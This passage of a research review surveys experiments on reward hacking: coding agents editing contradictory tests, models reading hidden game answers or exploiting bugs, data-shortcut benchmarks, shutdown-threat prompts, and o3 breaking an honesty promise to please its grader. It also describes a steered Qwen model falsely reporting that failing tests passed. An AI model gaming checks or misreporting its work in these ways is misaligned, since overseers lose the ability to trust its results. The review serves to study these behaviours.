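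The experiment also measured only accuracy. Its questions contained no planted loophole, so the results cannot show whether a larger tip makes a model more likely to cheat.

### Games with planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a benchmark in which a model plays text games with access to a simulated file system where the researchers planted loopholes. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, one file contains the answer, and a bug in the game's source code completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, a bug lets the player put a large disk on a smaller one. A program records each use of a loophole, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the model cheated.

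Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 Codex and Qwen3.6 Plus played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at three levels of stated stakes. At the lowest level, the prompt only told the model to win. At the middle level, it promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing. The highest level added that the model's existence depended on winning and that another model would replace it if it failed. Each model played each game ten times per level, for a total of 30 games per model at each level and 450 in all.

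The exploit rate barely changed with the stakes. Claude and Gemini even used the loopholes less often when threatened in the prompt, a result Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive.

With only 30 games per level, these declines may be noise. If a model's true exploit rate is 50% at two levels, its measured rates will differ by at least 13 percentage points in over a third of comparisons. The same noise could have hidden a moderate increase in one of the other models, so the results are better evidence against a large effect shared by all five.

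The prompts also differed in more than the stakes. At both higher levels, they included an instruction to win in as few turns as possible and a threat of punishment for mistakes. The demand for speed encourages looking up the answer, since opening files did not count as a turn. The threat could discourage this if the model treats breaking the rules as a mistake. The two effects may have cancelled out.

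Making the games harder had a much clearer effect. The researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, increased the disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled the sliding tiles more thoroughly. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose with each increase in difficulty.

One reason may be that a harder game makes the loophole more useful. Suppose a model that reads the answer always wins. If it would win 90% of easy games and 20% of hard games without cheating, then cheating raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points in an easy game and 80 in a hard one. Promising a bigger prize, by contrast, raises the value of an honest win as much as that of a dishonest one.

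The researchers also made the loophole harder to find by hiding the Wordle answer deeper among other files and, at the hardest level, encrypting it. The exploit rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Qwen and Kimi read the answer in all 30 games when the prompt told them where it was, and in none when they had to look for it.

In another experiment, three of the models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Remembering where the answer was lets a model find the next one with hardly any search, which is a simpler explanation than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive".

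In two-player games, the loopholes were a file containing the opponent's instructions and another that let the player insert text into what the opponent saw. Describing the opponent as very weak or as cutting-edge made little difference to how often models used these loopholes. Which model was playing mattered far more, both here and when 12 models played all 21 games in the benchmark. Each model played every game in five sequences of three, and a sequence counted as hacking if the model used a loophole at least once.

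| Loophole | Average exploit rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Using a bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A model that rarely used one loophole could still use another often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the solution in 1.8% of sequences but used a bug in 36%. An experiment with a single loophole could therefore mislead readers about how a model responds to higher stakes.

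### A shutdown threat in coding tasks

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) also found that a threat made no difference. They gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. They prompted the agent to follow the specification, but also told it that the task would be accepted when every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or made its program pass the faulty one.

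Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. The other three models in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated in 68% of runs without added pressure and in 67% under a threat of shutdown. When the prompt described repeated failure and criticism instead, they cheated in 86%. Each figure comes from 120 runs. Ozer and Nti separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results. In their planned analysis, which combined the two, no effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

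They suggest that a model may recognize a shutdown threat as part of a test, while repeated criticism looks like ordinary work. Another possibility is that a history of failure gives the model evidence that following the specification has not been enough and that the tests are what count, whereas a threat makes failure sound worse without adding information about how to succeed.

### Multiplying the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma

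In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each player tries to keep its own penalty low. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. Each player therefore gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

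Multiplying every penalty by the same number rescales the reward, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave as before. It also changes the text of the prompt, where a penalty of 6 becomes 0.6 or 60.

Huynh and colleagues multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 and 10 and had models play ten rounds against copies of themselves, with 40 games per setting. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, and Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Models that did well in English often did worse in Vietnamese. With the smallest penalties in Vietnamese, Claude seemed to aim for higher penalties instead of lower ones.

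Much of the same team then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). It covered five newer models, five languages and ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, with 200 games for each model at each multiplier, or 10,000 in total.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Change as penalties grew |
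|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | Rose steeply |

For every model, the differences between multipliers were too large to attribute to chance. Most of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or below. Between 1 and 1,000, the models showed no common pattern, so these results give little support to the idea that larger stakes change models' behavior in one direction. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's language, and English produced the largest swings in four of the five models. The languages are not strictly comparable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the model to maximize a reward.

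The prompts also gave each model a personality. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when called selfish than when called cooperative. Claude and Gemini reversed this pattern at larger penalties, but Qwen and Grok did not.

Models could produce this pattern by mistaking the penalties for winnings. The option that the researchers count as cooperation would then always give the individual more, so a selfish player would choose it and a cooperative player would choose the other. Han and colleagues checked that they had recorded the payoffs correctly, but say that this does not prove the models understood the game. They offer four other explanations, including that models process decimals such as 0.06 differently from whole numbers, and that the personality and the story about prisoners stay the same as the penalties grow. They cannot determine from their design which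 explanation is right.

Defecting in this game also breaks no rule. The experiments show that models can react to the size of the numbers in a prompt, but they do not measure an exploit rate.

### Choices that become less consistent

Larger numbers can also make a model's choices worse. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), four models repeatedly divided 100 points between two investments with different returns. The economists scored each model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single stable set of preferences could explain all its choices. Multiplying both returns by the same factor doesn't change the trade-off between the investments.

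Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 0.980 at the original stakes. Its score fell to 0.932 when the returns were ten times as high, 0.899 at a hundred times and 0.802 at a thousand times. People average between 0.881 and 0.980 in similar investment tasks, so at the highest stakes Qwen was less consistent than a typical group of people. In a second task, where the model shared points with another player, its score fell from 0.994 to 0.935 at a thousand times the stakes. The economists report no such decline for the other three models. Qwen's scores may have fallen because it handles large numbers badly, rather than because it was responding to temptation.

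Wang and colleagues also removed the payment rule from the investment task and told the models to choose whatever they liked most. This did not substantially change the models' consistency. They note that nobody can pay a model, and suspect that hypothetical payments have little effect on it.

### Wording that changes what seems allowed

Prompts can change the exploit rate a great deal without mentioning a bigger prize. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of tic-tac-toe to three older models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1. The opponent threatened to complete two lines and the model could block only one, so honest play would lose to a perfect opponent. The description listed the files that ran the game and a command for editing them. The table shows how often each model chose to edit a file.

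| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| You are evil; aim to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

The request for creativity had the largest effect, although it didn't mention a reward or punishment. It probably made editing the files look like what the user wanted. "Do anything" both stresses the importance of winning and appears to lift restrictions, so its effect is not clear evidence that higher stakes matter. A sixth instruction was never to consider a move that would lead to a loss. Models given this instruction hardly ever edited a file, but they left the game more than half of the time, which let them avoid losing without having to win.

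Malmqvist recorded only the models' stated choices, because there was no real game to play. Such choices can be a poor guide to behaviour. Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

Their coding experiment did measure actions, and wording mattered there too. In a further 280 runs, they added a sentence telling the agent to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave that test failing and explain the conflict. No model cheated, including the five that had cheated in 88% of comparable runs. By contrast, the threat of shutdown had made no difference. The original prompt had been ambiguous about whether the specification or passing the tests came first, so some of the cheating may have been a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

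Instructions were less effective in TextArena, whose ordinary prompts do not mention whether the player may read other files. Telling models to follow the rules lowered the exploit rate, and forbidding hacks lowered it further in all five models, but some models still used the loopholes. This test used the same three games and number of runs as the test of stakes.

*Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two much smaller models. The models took more shortcuts when the prompt explicitly permitted them to aim for visible success than when it applied general pressure about being evaluated. The prompt that stressed urgency changed the models' internal activity the most but had only a moderate effect on their behavior.

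### Why a threat may have no effect

The simplest explanation is that models do not believe the threat. A claim that a model's existence depends on a game of Wordle is hard to take seriously. If so, the models act on lower stakes than they are told. Some Amazon employees acted on higher stakes than they were told, because they suspected that token counts affected reviews even though the company said they did not. Disbelief would explain a flat exploit rate, but not a fall like the one in Claude and Gemini, if that fall was real.

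A threat seems to matter more when the prompt asks a model to imagine caring about it. In Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the shortcut in 25% of cases without pressure and 65% under a threat of shutdown, but only when the prompt told it to assume human impulses such as self-preservation. This may reflect how DeepSeek plays a frightened person more than how it behaves in its own work.

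Models may also cheat less because they recognize a test. Researchers often threaten models with shutdown in safety experiments, so a model that has learned about such experiments may behave better when it reads a similar threat. Direct evidence for this is lacking. Ozer and Nti had two models and a doctoral student look for signs of test recognition in 141 written answers. The student found none and the models flagged between three and six, which is too little agreement to rely on.

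A third possibility is that the models were already trying as hard as they could. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its coding runs, so no threat could have raised its rate. A maxed-out cheating rate can't fully explain the TextArena results, because most models cheated more when the same games became harder. But a model that already treats winning as its only goal has no reason to act differently when the prize grows. Similarly, the best policy stays the same when a designer multiplies every reward by ten.

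These experiments cannot separate the three explanations, partly because cheating took the models so little effort. A better test would deduct points for each file opened, say 5, and vary the reward for winning between 10, 100 and 1,000 points. A model should open more files as the reward grows if it weighs the stated payoffs, but not if it ignores them. The program could really deduct and award the points, which would give the model less reason to doubt them. The deductions would also measure how much effort the model puts into an exploit, in addition to how often it exploits.

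## Other predictors of exploitation: difficulty, training and near misses

In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, threats barely changed how often models cheated, but most models cheated more in harder games. Researchers have also varied how close people are to a goal, how useful a shortcut is and what training a model has had, and some of these factors change the exploit rate substantially. These effects matter because finding that bigger rewards don't change the exploit rate would mean little if nothing else changed it either.

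### One word short of a goal

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds in which to make words from seven letters. They told one group only to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, set at the 90th percentile of an earlier group's results. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it.

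Afterwards, the students checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But a final round had given each student a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without knowing the student's name.

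| Group | Students who made a false claim at least once | False claims in rounds with eight valid words |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal, no bonus | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal, $2 per round | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

The goal alone roughly doubled the share of students who made a false claim, although reaching it brought them no money or recognition. This effect was only just significant on a one-sided test. The bonus seemed to raise the share further, but chance could easily explain that difference. If the true shares were 22.7% and 30.2%, a study would need about 540 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and these groups had 44 and 53. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the money made no difference.

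Distance from the goal mattered much more. Judging from the published figures, students with a goal and no bonus made about 14 false claims, 10 of them in rounds where they were one word short. They falsely claimed to have met the goal in about a third of those rounds, but in less than 2% of the rounds they missed by more. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a small exaggeration is easier to justify and a narrow miss is more painful to admit. Stack Overflow users similarly put in the most effort just before a badge threshold.

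Honest mistakes are also more likely at eight words. A student who writes nine words, one of them not in the dictionary, has eight valid words but may sincerely claim nine. Students told only to do their best had little reason to lie, so their 15% gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes were. The researchers also compared false claims of success with false admissions of failure, since a careless student should make both. Students with a goal overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, while students without one made the two errors about equally often.

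A simple rule shows how the size of a reward and the distance from a goal might interact. Suppose a claim of success is worth V to a student, and each word of exaggeration causes discomfort worth c. A student who is d words short lies if

V > c·d

Doubling V doubles the largest miss a student is willing to lie about, so a bonus should add lies about larger misses, where few people would otherwise lie. Consistent with this, students with the bonus made about 20 false claims in rounds they had missed by more than one word, compared with about 4 in the group with only a goal. But 16 students made all the false claims in the bonus group, so a few students who were willing to lie about large misses could account for the difference.

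The bonus did not lead students to take as much money as they could. They had received $14 in an envelope and had to return what they had not earned, and nobody watched them do it. Only one student kept money for a round without claiming success in it, and that student kept one extra dollar.

### A task that keeps going badly

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as a reason to look for something similar inside language models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had three models write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or finding a leak behind a bathroom wall. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story to define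 a "task badness" direction. They could then measure how strongly a model's activations pointed in that direction at any moment.

As a check, they gave the models a sentence reporting how many attempts at a task had failed and how many seconds a test had taken. The measure rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, such as by editing a test. The instructions forbade this. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model cheated, task badness fell almost to its level in a solvable version of the task.

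However, the measure would often give false alarms. In 73% of the honest runs, it reached at some point the level at which cheating began in other runs. A rise within a run was more informative than any particular level.

To test whether the direction causes cheating, the researchers changed Qwen's activations while it worked, keeping the reward the same. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 97% to 39% of runs on one task, and adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87% on another.

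These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains much less. When the researchers subtracted twice as much, cheating stopped, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed, and an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat. When they subtracted the smaller amount, the model still recognized that the tests contradicted each other and kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. Some of those runs might have ended in cheating if the limit had been higher.

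The other two models showed weaker or different patterns. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating in Gemma-4-31B from 42% to 20% on one task, but had no effect on another, where it was unclear whether the model was allowed to copy a competitor's work. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was as high in runs where the model failed without cheating as in runs where it cheated.

Repeated failure also differs from a near miss. The students in Schweitzer's study lied most when they had almost succeeded, whereas task badness increases with repeated failure. The two may coincide in the coding tasks, because a model that has fixed the real bug may have only a contradictory test left to pass. To separate them, a researcher would have to vary the numbers of past failures and remaining tests independently.

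Some newer models don't cheat on such tasks. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven coding tasks, each with a real bug and a contradictory test they were forbidden to change. In the 46 runs where the contradiction was the only pressure, no model edited the test. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in most of the coding runs by Ozer and Nti, whose prompt was more ambiguous. Failure may raise the exploit rate only in models already inclined to cheat under the instructions given.

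### Optional shortcuts in data

Honest work always fails on a task with contradictory tests, but *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) made cheating optional. An agent receives a table of data and writes a program that predicts one column from 50 others. Until time runs out, it tries to improve the program's score on a public test set, which it can check as often as it likes. The researchers then score the final program on hidden data that lacks the shortcut available during the task.

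In one task, the rows belong to groups, such as the records of individual users, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the row's 50 features, β·x is the part that an honest program can learn, and b is a random amount specific to the user. The same users appear in the training and test data, so a program can improve its score by averaging each user's known values. The hidden data contains new users, and the trick fails. In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In a third, the values are coin flips, so no honest program can do better than 50%.

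Two AI judges examined the work of seven agents and found reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% for the shared users, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8%.

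The 57.1% can include runs without deliberate cheating, because the judges' instructions also covered ordinary optimization that produced a program scoring well on the public data and badly on the hidden data. For example, averaging a user's known values is sensible if the same users will appear again, and the basic prompt did not mention that the hidden data would contain new users. Most agents showed some awareness of the shortcut, but recommending it could count as awareness. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%.

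Clarifying the prompt with a rule that warned against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. Its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 points.

Dataset size mattered more. The exploitation rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000, although the task with shared users did not follow this pattern. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest signal easier to learn.

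That explanation cannot apply to the coin flips, where there is nothing to learn. A small test set also makes luck more rewarding. With 100 rows, the public test set has only 20, and an agent that tries 20 random prediction rules and keeps the best will score about 71% on average, 21 points above chance. With 100,000 rows, the test set has 20,000, and the best of 20 random rules scores about 50.7%, less than one point above chance. Part of the fall may therefore be due to reward size, although the researchers attributed it to difficulty.

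Before building the benchmark, the researchers also raised the stated stakes in a few pilot runs. They told agents that were improving a small language model that the results would appear in a funding demonstration and had to be strong. None clearly cheated, but neither had the agents without this pressure. In another task, agents cheated in four of five runs without explicit rules, for instance by training on the test questions, and in none of four runs with the rules. These runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, so the comparison is only suggestive.

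Difficulty may also matter during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that including easier problems can reduce reward hacking.

### Models before and after training for reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by letting them write out their thinking and rewarding correct answers, mostly to mathematics and coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair was a further-trained version of the first. In every pair, the exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher after this training. These increases are relative, so a rate of 20% that rose by 170% would become 54%.

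The OLMo 3 pair had the smallest increase. Its first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other models, so it had picked up some of their habits. Averaged across models, the exploit rate quadrupled in coding tests and rose by 43% in other tests. Coding problems were common in the training, so the models may have been repeating exploits that had earned them rewards.

Ability explains part of the difference. One of the harder tests required several steps at a command line, and some of the earlier models struggled with it too much to have exploited it. The later models also wrote more often about features of a task that made gaming possible, but the earlier ones may have noticed them without mentioning them. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general habit of reasoning about how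 to succeed.

Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested at low and high reasoning settings gamed more at the high setting, but in three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models also gamed a lot with no reasoning, so more reasoning does not always increase gaming.

Giving models an honest alternative reduced exploitation in some cases. In one test, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. A simple program would check only that every answer existed and had the right format. When the prompt told models to skip any task they could not complete, the exploit rate was below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which invented an answer in 7% of runs. The same approach worked less well in coding tests.

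Two earlier studies linked gaming to ability and optimization pressure, and neither had to increase the size of the reward to produce it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents often earned more of a flawed proxy reward and less of the true one, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that a language model's score from a learned reward model could keep rising with further optimization while the true quality of its output fell.

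A recent equation makes the role of reward size more precise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread during training. A simple equation of this kind is

L(t + 1) = L(t) + k·g

where L(t) is the logarithm of a behaviour's odds after t batches of training, k is a constant for the training method, and g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives. The report measures g in standard deviations of the rewards within a group of attempts, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged, as with group normalization.

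If k·g is 0.05, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 50% after about 92 batches, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 276. The developers fitted the constant to a single run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The same method predicted whether certain kinds of misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions. How common a behaviour is at the start and how much it earns relative to its rivals therefore seem to be much better guides to whether it will spread than the number of points the designer attached to it.

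### Learning to please the grader

A model can earn rewards without representing the idea of a reward, as the racing boat did. But a language model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares the developer's aims when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

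To change what a model believes about its grader, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that values finishing the task. They used training because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize a test. Either reaction could also help explain why threats had so little effect in the prompt experiments.

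The researchers applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty therefore depended far more than the earlier copy's on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

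Training on cheating had a similar effect in another model, gpt-oss-120b. The original model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for versions that had already learned to cheat on tests.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning did seem to raise the exploit rate in the OLMo 3 pair that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. If both results are right, training can raise a model's exploit rate without making the grader's approval its goal.

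Varied training may favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task for 1,000 updates, ten for each kind. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced ten times, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced all 1,000 times. If each reinforcement multiplies a behaviour's odds by 1.01, the trick's odds grow by about 10% and the habit's by a factor of about 21,000. A habit that starts at one in a million then reaches about 2%, while a trick that starts at 1% reaches only 1.1%. If all 1,000 updates had come from a single kind of task, the trick would have grown as fast as the habit and reached more than 99%.

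*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training.

### Would a reward-seeker chase a trivial score?

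A model that has learned to seek scores in general might pursue a trivial one because its training did little to distinguish small rewards from large ones. Under group normalization, an attempt that beats the others by a hundredth of a point can get as much reinforcement as one that beats them by a whole point. A model trained this way could learn to pursue any higher score, however small the gain.

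A model may also go after a trivial score because it has nothing better to pursue at the time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions. If a trivial score is the only reward on offer, such a model has no larger one to save its effort for. Redwood Research also thinks that many fitness-seeking models would be satisfied at modest or even trivial cost, which suggests that small rewards could influence them.

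The best evidence for this comes from choices of little practical importance. Højmark and colleagues also taught models that, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones. Across 14 coding tests, the later copies of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences on such style choices.

However, the reward may not have been trivial to the model even though the choice was, because the model may have believed that the grader's approval mattered a great deal, whatever it was for. A model that seeks its grader's approval may also ignore a badge or a leaderboard that it does not associate with the grader. And a competent reward-seeker should ignore a trivial score if pursuing it risked losing a larger one.

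These experiments do not test the idea directly, because they varied what the grader rewarded and not the size of the reward. A direct test could use the same method with some documents in which the grader gives 0.01 points for double quotation marks and others in which it gives 10. If the model followed the grader equally often in both cases, its reward-seeking would not depend on the size of the reward.

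### Putting reward size on the same scale

Percentages are hard to compare across studies because a rate of 97% has little room to rise. Odds, the share of cases with gaming divided by the share without, are easier to compare. For example, a rate of 75% gives odds of 3.

| Change | Exploit rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of nine words instead of "do your best" (Schweitzer and colleagues) | 10.5% to 22.7% | 2.5 |
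| Bonus of $2 per round added to the goal (Schweitzer and colleagues) | 22.7% to 30.2% | 1.5 |
| One word short instead of further away, no bonus (Schweitzer and colleagues) | 1.7% to 34.5% | 31 |
| 100 rows of data instead of 100,000 (Prasad and colleagues) | 47.9% to 70.7% | 2.6 |
| No rule against shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | 54.0% to 60.2% | 1.3 |
| Belief that the grader rewards finishing, late copy of o3 (Højmark and colleagues) | 9% to 87% | 68 |
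| Payoffs ten times as high (Le Maux and colleagues) | 32.5% to 31.6% | 1.0 |
| Payoffs forty times as high (Le Maux and colleagues) | 32.5% to 20.0% | 0.5 |

The comparison is indirect because few of these studies varied both reward size and another factor. The rows also mix students with language models, and lies with shortcuts in data. The largest numbers come from extreme contrasts, such as the opposite beliefs about the grader that Højmark and colleagues compared. Honest miscounts also make the figure for near misses too high.

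Schweitzer and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they tested a goal and a bonus on the same task. The estimated effect of the goal is larger, but the groups were so small that the bonus could have multiplied the odds of a false claim by anything from about 0.6 to 3.7. They also tested only one bonus, so their results cannot show whether $20 per round would have led to more false claims than $2.
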